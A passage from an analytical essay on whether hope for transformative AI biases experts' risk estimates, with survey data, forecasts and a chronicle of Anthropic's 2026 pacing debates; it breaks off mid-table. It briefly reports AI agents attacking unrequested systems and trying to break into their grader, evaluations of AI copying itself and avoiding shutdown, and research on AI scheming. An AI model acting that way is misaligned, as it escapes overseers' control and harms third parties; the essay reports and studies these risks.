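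Other reports have the same limitation. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* drew on an essay in which David A. Price called such people "cheerful apocalyptics", but its headline implies more than accounts of a few individuals can support. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, reported the guest's worry that prominent people in AI can't agree that humans should stay in control. The guest also observed that very few people can build the most advanced systems, so their personal beliefs could matter a great deal. Even a rare view could be important if the head of an AI company holds it.

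A commenter on Astral Codex Ten referred to the "5-10%" of people in AI development who would accept AI replacing humanity, but didn't cite a survey. The figure resembles an estimate that the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave from memory, based on his own conversations. He may be right, but the people who discuss extinction with a safety researcher are not a random sample of those in AI development.

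In the best-known survey of AI researchers, respondents instead gave probabilities for outcomes such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the question was worded in several ways, and that in 2023 the median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one. One version was about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". A respondent who expected worthy machines to replace us would have had to decide whether this counted as "extremely bad", and the answers don't show how such respondents decided.

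*The memetics of AI successionism* suggests that these ideas may spread because they are comforting. Someone who builds AI and fears that it will end humanity is in a painful position, which is easier to bear if they believe the end would be noble or inevitable. That would not make the belief false, but if the explanation is right, successionism should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among engineers in other fields. A survey could test this by asking both groups whether they would accept the peaceful disappearance of humanity if conscious machines took its place, then repeating the question without the word "peaceful".

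## Whether hope biases estimates of how likely disaster is

People who are comforted by the idea of AI as a worthy successor to humanity might also settle on a comfortingly low probability of disaster. Critics accuse transhumanists both of exaggerating the danger, because they believe extravagant things about AI, and of playing it down, because they want what AI would bring. Both accusations could be true, because an estimate of AI risk depends on how likely powerful AI is and how likely it is to cause disaster if built, and hope can raise the first estimate while lowering the second.

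### Arrival and conditional risk

A forecaster has to judge how likely very powerful AI is to exist by some date, such as 2100, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. Call these the chance of arrival and the conditional risk. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker AI, the overall risk is their product:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(powerful AI) × *P*(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Suppose a sceptic thinks powerful AI has only a 10% chance of arriving but would be hard to control, while an enthusiast is almost sure that it will arrive and be benign. They would give nearly the same estimate of the overall risk, even though they disagree about both how likely powerful AI is and how dangerous it would be.

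| Invented forecaster | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts powerful AI, but would fear it | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Expects powerful AI and trusts it | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Expects powerful AI and fears it | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Doubts powerful AI and would trust it | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

In this example, believing in transformative technology makes the estimated risk nine times higher, and believing that superintelligence will be benign makes it ten times lower. The young Yudkowsky believed both. When he stopped believing that superintelligence would be benign but still expected it to be powerful, his estimate of the danger had to rise, although the future he hoped for had not changed. So if we know only that somebody is a transhumanist, we can guess that they think superintelligence is likely to arrive, but not how likely they think disaster is overall.

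The last two rows resemble two groups of real people. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways of improving predictions, ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes 22 participants. Half were specialists who were worried about AI. The other half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in prediction tournaments. The median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

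Much of this gap concerned speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The researchers also asked about the next thousand years, this time counting a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The worried group's median was then 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours highlighted this result in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Because the researchers both lengthened the period and widened the list of outcomes, nobody can tell which change did more to close the gap. The sceptics evidently don't think AI is inherently safe, since they gave a 30% chance of severe harm.

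The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

### Wanting the benefits

Someone who longs for a cure for ageing has a motive to believe that powerful AI will come soon and be safe. That would raise their estimate of the chance that it arrives and lower their estimate of the risk of disaster if it does. Owning shares in an AI company creates the same motive. A researcher whose salary and reputation depend on warning people has a motive to overestimate that risk, and also the chance of arrival, because funders don't pay for research on a danger they think will never come.

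One testable version of the charge is that people predict the Singularity because they hope it will save them from death. If so, their predicted dates should fall just before they expect to die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and found no sign of this. They also found that over a third of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years after the forecaster made them, with little difference between experts and amateurs. That is a poor record, but it looks more like a habit of choosing dates soon enough to interest people and distant enough to avoid embarrassment.

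Cryonics offers another test, because people who pay for it have an interest in believing that it works. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, newcomers gave the average frozen person a 21% chance of revival, and long-standing members gave 15%. None of the newcomers had signed up to be frozen, while roughly one in eight of the long-standing members had. The more committed group was therefore less confident, which is the opposite of what we would expect from wishful thinking. Its members seem to have thought cryonics was unlikely to work but worth the price. This evidence is limited, because the respondents chose to take part and because forum members who are careful about cryonics could still be careless about AI.

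Evidence about money is weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that the company's market value reached about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, then fell towards $1 trillion. The company had warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one shows little about what anybody believes. Amodei's estimate of 20 to 30 percent is more informative because it came from an internal memo, which could hardly have served as publicity.

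A high stated risk doesn't rule out self-interest, though. A person can sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity and still overestimate how much safer everyone will be if their own company builds it first. That error would leave both factors unchanged and show only in what the person decides to do.

Money can also distort what AI companies publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This is one person's account of one company, but if it is typical, AI companies' published research will make the conditional risk look lower than their own staff think it is.

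Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for excessive trust in technology in 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled sentences, for example as promising a utopian future or as treating technology as the driver of progress, then compared how much of each text supported the doctrine with how much opposed it. The executives' support for the doctrine varied widely. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, their views moved further apart, and support generally grew. Many of them acknowledged risks only to introduce proposals for more technology.

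One would expect this pattern if motive lowered estimates of the conditional risk, since a danger that more technology can fix is not very frightening. But the texts were written to persuade, and Pérez-Urbina warns that his scores don't measure anyone's beliefs. The growth after ChatGPT is also ambiguous, because the product both made the executives richer and gave them better grounds for optimism. A stronger test, which nobody seems to have done, would be to collect anonymous estimates from the same people before they received shares and again some years later.

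### Who joins the field

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of reducing the danger, so the average estimate among safety researchers would be high even if they all reasoned well. Selection raises both factors in their estimates. In companies that build AI, selection may lower the average estimate of the conditional risk, because the most alarmed people refuse to join or eventually leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. Nolan reported that he joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public.

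A small survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 gives an idea of the effect. They asked several groups to assume that human-level AI would someday exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The 72 respondents from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence gave, on average, 28% to an extremely good outcome and 24% to an existential catastrophe. The averages for 29 of the most cited AI researchers were 20% and 8%.

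The conference-goers therefore thought both extreme outcomes were more likely, as we would expect if they agreed that AI would be powerful but disagreed about whether it would be good or bad. But one of the two conferences was about the risks of AI, which probably explains part of the 24%.

Katja Grace and colleagues wanted the views of researchers who had not gathered to discuss the subject, so they invited everyone who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their 2023 survey drew 2,778 responses, about 15% of those invited. As in the earlier survey, respondents had to assume that human-level AI existed, so their answers about outcomes measure the conditional risk directly. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to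 extremely good ones.

Most people who publish at these conferences have no connection with the Extropians or their successors, so the survey's median of about 5% for extremely bad outcomes is good evidence that people can take the danger seriously without first adopting transhumanist hopes. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply, and Grace's group, AI Impacts, has close ties to the rationalist movement. But AI Impacts invited researchers based on their publications, which limits selection bias much better than recruiting on a forum does.

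The respondents were much less consistent about when advanced AI would arrive. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the date forecast in a survey the year before. For machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view that hope could bias.

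Estimates from people who work on AI risk are higher. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people at organisations concerned with long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that AI would fail to do what its deployers intended and so leave the future drastically worse than it could have been. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5%, because it is an overall risk rather than a conditional one and counts lost potential as well as extinction. People who have studied the arguments for longer may also understand them better, which could explain part of the difference.

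A similar pattern appears within effective altruism, where Rethink Priorities' surveys have repeatedly found that more involved members rank AI risk more highly. Members may be persuaded by what they learn, or unpersuaded members may leave. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following newcomers for several years, including those who leave.

LessWrong's members did not simply adopt the fears of the forum's founder. In the 2012 survey, 23% of respondents chose an engineered pandemic as the catastrophe most likely to wipe out most of humanity, and about 14% chose unfriendly AI. In the same series of surveys, members have also estimated the chance that frozen people will be revived, that someone now alive will reach the age of 1,000, and that humanity will get to 2100 without a catastrophe killing nine-tenths of it. Many of the anonymised answers are public, so researchers could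 check whether members who expect to live for centuries also think disaster is less likely. That would be a more direct test of whether hope biases risk estimates than any of the studies above.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of people inside and outside an AI company, covers only how likely they think advanced AI is to arrive, not how likely they think it is to cause disaster. It found that 91% of Anthropic's responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

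*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes the design in detail. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff without weighting. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% who did so on each question, while staff could only skip questions. When Morning Consult repeated the questions in September, the public's figure rose from 39% to 44%.

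Anthropic's staff own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work there. Either would produce a gap like this one. But staff also have different experience of AI from the public. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public reported that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Someone who works with such systems could expect a great deal of them without being biased.

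The two groups broadly agreed about what AI can do now. They also agreed about the economics, since people in both who expected AI to take over more of their own job expected higher unemployment. This fits Sacher and colleagues' view that the groups differ about future capabilities and share a theory of the labour market. (The company that published these findings profits when people expect rapid progress, so an outside replication would be useful.)

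When the researchers put the public's and employees' answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median American's implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, roughly double the usual rate, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Belief in transformative technology is no longer confined to one movement, though the model itself may account for part of these figures.

### Who reviews whose work

A closed community tends to strengthen its members' existing beliefs. This would raise estimates of both factors among people worried about AI, and lower estimates of the conditional risk among executives and investors.

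Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, chooses a job at an AI company after encountering the movement's ideas, and in the evenings reads papers on the movement's forums about making that company's models safer. At each stage, the same people give the student both moral reasons and factual claims.

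This explains how an error could survive for a long time, but it doesn't show that there is an error. Most scientific fields also train their own recruits and judge their own papers. Some of the prizes also rewarded dissent. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates. Its published estimates were a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100 and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The contest ended two months later, when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed.

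Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. It also reports that many researchers in Berkeley and San Francisco share friends, houses and partners with people at the companies they study or the foundations that fund them. These researchers publish on forums or as preprints, partly because even the fastest conference takes about three months and reviewing in computer science is often bad. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it has little reason to exaggerate its criticism of the funder's circle.

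The best account of how insularity could distort evidence is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers raised the animals like children, collected striking anecdotes and hoped for fame. One of them, Herb Terrace, recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and counted the signs. He saw on the recordings that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, who often strung signs together until he got food.

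Summerfield and colleagues fear that worried researchers will likewise see scheming in ambiguous behaviour, especially because a small, overlapping group of people writes most of the papers. That would inflate their estimates of the conditional risk. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions, less reliance on anecdote and clearer theories. They also accept that scheming is possible in principle, and they want better methods because the risk may be serious. Their paper is therefore a reason to discount particular experiments from before mid-2025, but it does not show that the danger is small.

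In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used network analysis to measure the isolation between the two fields, mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers taken separately and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Randomly reshuffling the safety and ethics labels did not produce such figures.

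The divide is real but less complete than it sounds. Of the authors in the network, all of whom had at least two papers, 51% had used key terms from both fields. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much work on existential risk appears, and an author's choice of colleagues is only indirect evidence about their judgement. The ethics camp is nearly as closed as the safety camp. Critics are also connected to one another. Ahmed's paper came out in the same special issue as one by Torres, and Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* is a joint interview with both of them and the issue's editors.

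If insularity were the main reason for high estimates, they should fall when worried people spend time with well-informed sceptics. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 came close to testing this, and neither side moved substantially towards the other. Unfamiliarity with the objections therefore can't explain much of the gap, at least for those participants. Insularity could still matter in a subtler way, because people who will return to friends and employers with firm views may find it hard to change their minds in a few weeks. Some safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) accepted the criticism in general terms, listing insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument among the field's mistakes.

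### What the AI results of 2026 can settle

People outside the movement have also been raising their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

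Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. These estimates are far more cautious than the views of Anthropic's staff, but most academics would have thought them wild when the Extropians were writing. The question was worded indirectly, so the answers need careful interpretation. The panel's first report presented answers about what panellists would later agree on as if they were direct probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out, according to readers' comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

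Cautious forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress. In a tournament that the institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In April 2026 the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert about an hour and a half, according to METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached three hours and six minutes.

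Forecasters closer to the AI risk community have revised their timelines in both directions, which a fixed hope about when AGI will arrive would not lead them to do. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers known for expecting AGI very soon, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), their group shortened its timelines slightly and expressed more confidence in them.

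These results strongly support a premise shared by transhumanists and worried researchers, that very powerful AI could arrive within decades and perhaps within years. People can now reach that view by looking at what AI systems do, so hope is no longer needed to explain it. If the sceptic in the first row of the table raised the chance of arrival from 10% to 90%, their estimate of the overall risk would have to rise from 2% to 18%. The trusting enthusiast's estimate would stay at 1.8%, because they already expected powerful AI to arrive.

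The same results barely help us decide between the enthusiast and the person who expects powerful AI and fears it, because both predicted them. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. Tests of capability don't show whether a system much cleverer than its supervisors would do what they intend, or whether people would notice in time if it didn't. Fast progress may indirectly raise the conditional risk by leaving less time for safety research, or lower it by providing AI systems that can help with that research, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

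The panel's experts have become more impressed by AI while remaining fairly hopeful. About 58% of them and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found wide gaps between experts' and the public's views on jobs, the economy and healthcare. But Grace's survey showed that someone who expects a good outcome overall may still see a considerable chance of a terrible one.

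As people come to expect advanced AI with more confidence, the lowest estimates of risk become harder to defend. A superforecaster who gives an 80% chance that it will arrive by 2100, but keeps the sceptics' 2023 estimate of 0.12% for the overall risk, is implying a 0.15% risk if it does arrive. The median in Grace's survey was more than thirty times as high. Such a forecaster can no longer rely on doubting that the technology will exist, but might argue that it will arrive too late to do its worst by 2100, or that societies will adapt as they have to other inventions.

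A good record of forecasting AI progress also doesn't identify whose estimates of conditional risk to trust. When the institute compared its 2022 forecasts with what had happened by 2025, participants whose near-term forecasts were more accurate were not systematically more or less worried about existential risk than the others.

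## Which policies the hope rules in and out

Two people who both put the chance of an AI disaster at 20% may want different policies. One may expect superintelligence to end disease and ageing, while the other expects a somewhat richer version of the present. Only the first will think that a world without superintelligence would miss nearly everything it could have had. That person may argue fiercely about when to build it and who should do so, but has already decided that it should be built.

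### When rather than whether

Bostrom's break-even calculation for lifespans also applies to the value of the whole future. If a good future with superintelligence is worth twice as much as a permanent future without it, a permanent ban is better when building it carries more than a 50% risk of losing everything. If the good future is worth a hundred times as much, the risk has to exceed 99% and stay there forever. That last condition is hard to meet, because even someone who is sure that today's engineers would fail may expect engineers in the 23rd century to succeed. People with great hopes will therefore nearly always prefer a long delay to a permanent ban.

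Most calls for prohibition allow for the ban to be lifted under certain conditions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the ban was to be "not lifted before" scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. This wording does not show that the signatories were utopians, because people who wanted a permanent ban could also sign, expecting that the conditions would never be met.

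People also stop asking whether to build superintelligence because they think somebody will build it regardless. That belief gives them a reason to concentrate on who builds it and when, even if they dread the result. It is a prediction about politics, so evidence about treaties and enforcement is relevant to it, though that evidence doesn't bear on how valuable the future could be. This belief and the hope often appear together, which makes it hard to tell how much the hope influences people's views on policy.

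### A ban from people who want the future

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strictest proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that AI companies train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses what the systems end up wanting. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence. They conclude that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone.

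Their remedy is an international treaty under which governments would gather the computing power needed for advanced AI into monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of about eight of the best 2024 chips. Publishing research on more efficient training would become illegal, because better methods would let people do the same work with fewer chips. If a country refused to comply and diplomacy failed, the others should be ready to destroy its data centres.

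These measures follow from a very high estimate of risk rather than from modest hopes. Yudkowsky has suggested using the time gained to make people more intelligent, so that they could eventually solve the problem. The strictest policy on AI therefore leaves room for another transhumanist project, human enhancement, and perhaps depends on it. Bostrom, whose models for people now alive mostly favour much shorter delays, reversed the book's title in a passage that Häggström quotes: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

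The two men disagree mainly about whether the risk would fall within a human lifetime. If learning to build superintelligence safely would take two centuries, the hope gives nobody now alive a reason to favour an early attempt, except as a desperate gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to assume that governments could keep such a treaty in force for as long as it took, while chips and algorithms improved and more people became able to break it.

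### Amodei's careful company

Amodei expects to need far less time. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he argued that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. This might include preventing or treating almost all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also argued that even a very intelligent AI would not transform the world overnight, because experiments take time, some data does not exist, and laws and habits slow change.

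Although the essay is best known for its medical hopes, it also proposed a geopolitical policy, an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep its rivals from catching up. It would then offer the benefits to other countries in return for their support. The essay therefore recommended speed, at least relative to authoritarian states.

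In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) turned to the dangers of powerful AI, whose arrival he called a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is certain and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", because regulation can destroy economic value, coerce people who may be right to doubt the risks, and worsen the problem it was meant to solve. He thought stronger rules might well become necessary, but should wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger. He did not think democracies could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing the technology, given its economic and military value.

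Quartz took the essay to mean that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Häggström objected to Amodei's complaint in the essay that critics talk like science fiction, replying that this is hard to avoid when chief executives plan to fill a data centre with artificial geniuses. The essay's assumptions are also unbalanced, because Amodei is hopeful about controlling a machine cleverer than any Nobel Prize winner but close to fatalistic about a worldwide agreement not to build one, although both would be unprecedented.

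Amodei believes that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer, an effect he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says, for example, that he asks people who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon become interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

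The strategy reduces risk only if Anthropic's greater care and its influence on other companies outweigh the danger it adds by speeding up the race. Nobody has measured either effect, but an invented example shows how they could compare. Suppose that without Anthropic, whichever company built superintelligence first would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. With Anthropic in the race, there is one chance in three that it gets there first, at a risk of 15%, and its example lowers the other companies' risk to 23%. The overall risk falls to about 20%. But if another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds six percentage points to every company's risk, the total rises to about 26%, slightly higher than it would have been without Anthropic.

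The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the trade is bad. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages others to do both, and Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can set a good example from second place.

### Andreessen and the cost of slowing down

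Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, sees no such dilemma. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), he argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had its development not been blocked, are "a form of murder". He lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas behind a campaign against technology. He also hopes for a population of fifty billion or more on Earth, and then the settlement of other planets. He still says he is not a utopian, because he takes people as they are and expects progress to come from markets.

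Andreessen's argument about lives resembles Bostrom's, except that he sets the risk to zero. If powerful AI had no chance of killing everyone, every year of delay would be pure loss. He therefore differs from Yudkowsky in assuming away the danger that would make delay worthwhile, not in placing more value on human life. In the manifesto, he asserts this assumption more than he argues for it.

The word "murder" adds little. Drug regulators also delay treatments that would have saved people, and almost nobody calls this murder, because untested drugs kill people too. Anyone who complains that regulators are too slow has to compare the deaths caused by delay with the deaths caused by untested drugs. Andreessen has an obvious interest as an investor, but his general faith in technology and markets predates the current boom, so the evidence does not support explaining the manifesto by that interest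 alone. The followers of e/acc whom he lists among his inspirations go further than he does, and some are indifferent to whether intelligence stays human.

### Buterin and defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to the manifesto a month later with "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has done immense good and that delaying it usually does great harm, but he treated AI as an exception because it might displace humans as the most capable beings on the planet. He also disliked the gentler outcome in which superintelligent machines look after people, because they would be little more than pets.

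His alternative is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He wants developers to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and to prefer those that don't require a central authority. His examples include vaccines, air filtration that stops infections spreading indoors, software that can be proved secure, and tools that help large groups check claims. A society with these defences could survive more mistakes, whether or not anyone slowed AI down. For the longer term, he imagined people connecting their brains to computers, and eventually uploading their minds, to keep up with AI.

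Bostrom had made a related proposal in 2002, that governments should delay dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones. The main attraction of Buterin's version is that it requires less of governments, but defences take years to build, and many technologies serve both attack and defence. This is its main weakness. He recognised part of the problem in a sequel in January 2025, where he considered what to do if superintelligence came before defences were ready. He suggested legal liability first and, if that was not enough, giving governments the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

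Buterin and Yudkowsky share the transhumanist hope for a future beyond present human limits, yet Buterin would begin with air filters and Yudkowsky with a treaty backed by force. Their choice of policy depends on how much time they think there is and how great they think the danger is, rather than on the hope they share.

### Anthropic's year

Anthropic has tried to act on both the hope and the fear. Its original safety policy, the responsible scaling policy, contained what amounted to a promise to stop. Sarah Myers West, a co-director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that if the company came to believe its tools' capabilities had outrun its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

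In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a single company in a race, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. The promise had been valuable because it would hold even when keeping it put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

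By late July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, 533 of them at Anthropic, had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

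Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. This fits both his January position that stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence and Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late.

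Amodei's essay still expresses the hope, opening with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and with his father's death from an illness that became curable a few years later. He wrote that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or hands it to authoritarian powers.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic's invitation examining internal data and interviewing staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

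The estimate is uncertain enough that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main calculation gave 1.9, but including other companies' models in the comparison lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

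The doubling shows how large the acceleration was, but it doesn't prove hypocrisy. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the previous year and a half, and only the last seven weeks of the research came after Amodei's essay, which had cited the acceleration as a reason to slow down.

Two weeks later, on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market launch, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The letter says that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and that people should reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good". Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) describes a range of signatories that includes Soares, who wants to ban superintelligence; Guillaume Verdon,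 the founder of e/acc, who wants to accelerate AI; and Torres, who rejects the hopes of both. Such a broad coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic does not depend on any one view of AI risk, but its members could not have agreed on what should replace the company's strategy.

Amodei answered many of these charges in his speech at the public offering on 19 November. According to the Washington Post report excerpted on Slashdot, he promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. Taken literally, this promise restores much of what the company gave up in February, but it leaves open who would judge whether there was enough confidence and what would happen if there wasn't.

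### How much six weeks buys

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its future models.

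Anthropic would try a 14-day version by itself. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that the company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

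Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would gain, using a model of AI progress from his group, the AI Futures Project. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe them throughout rapid self-improvement.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
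|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
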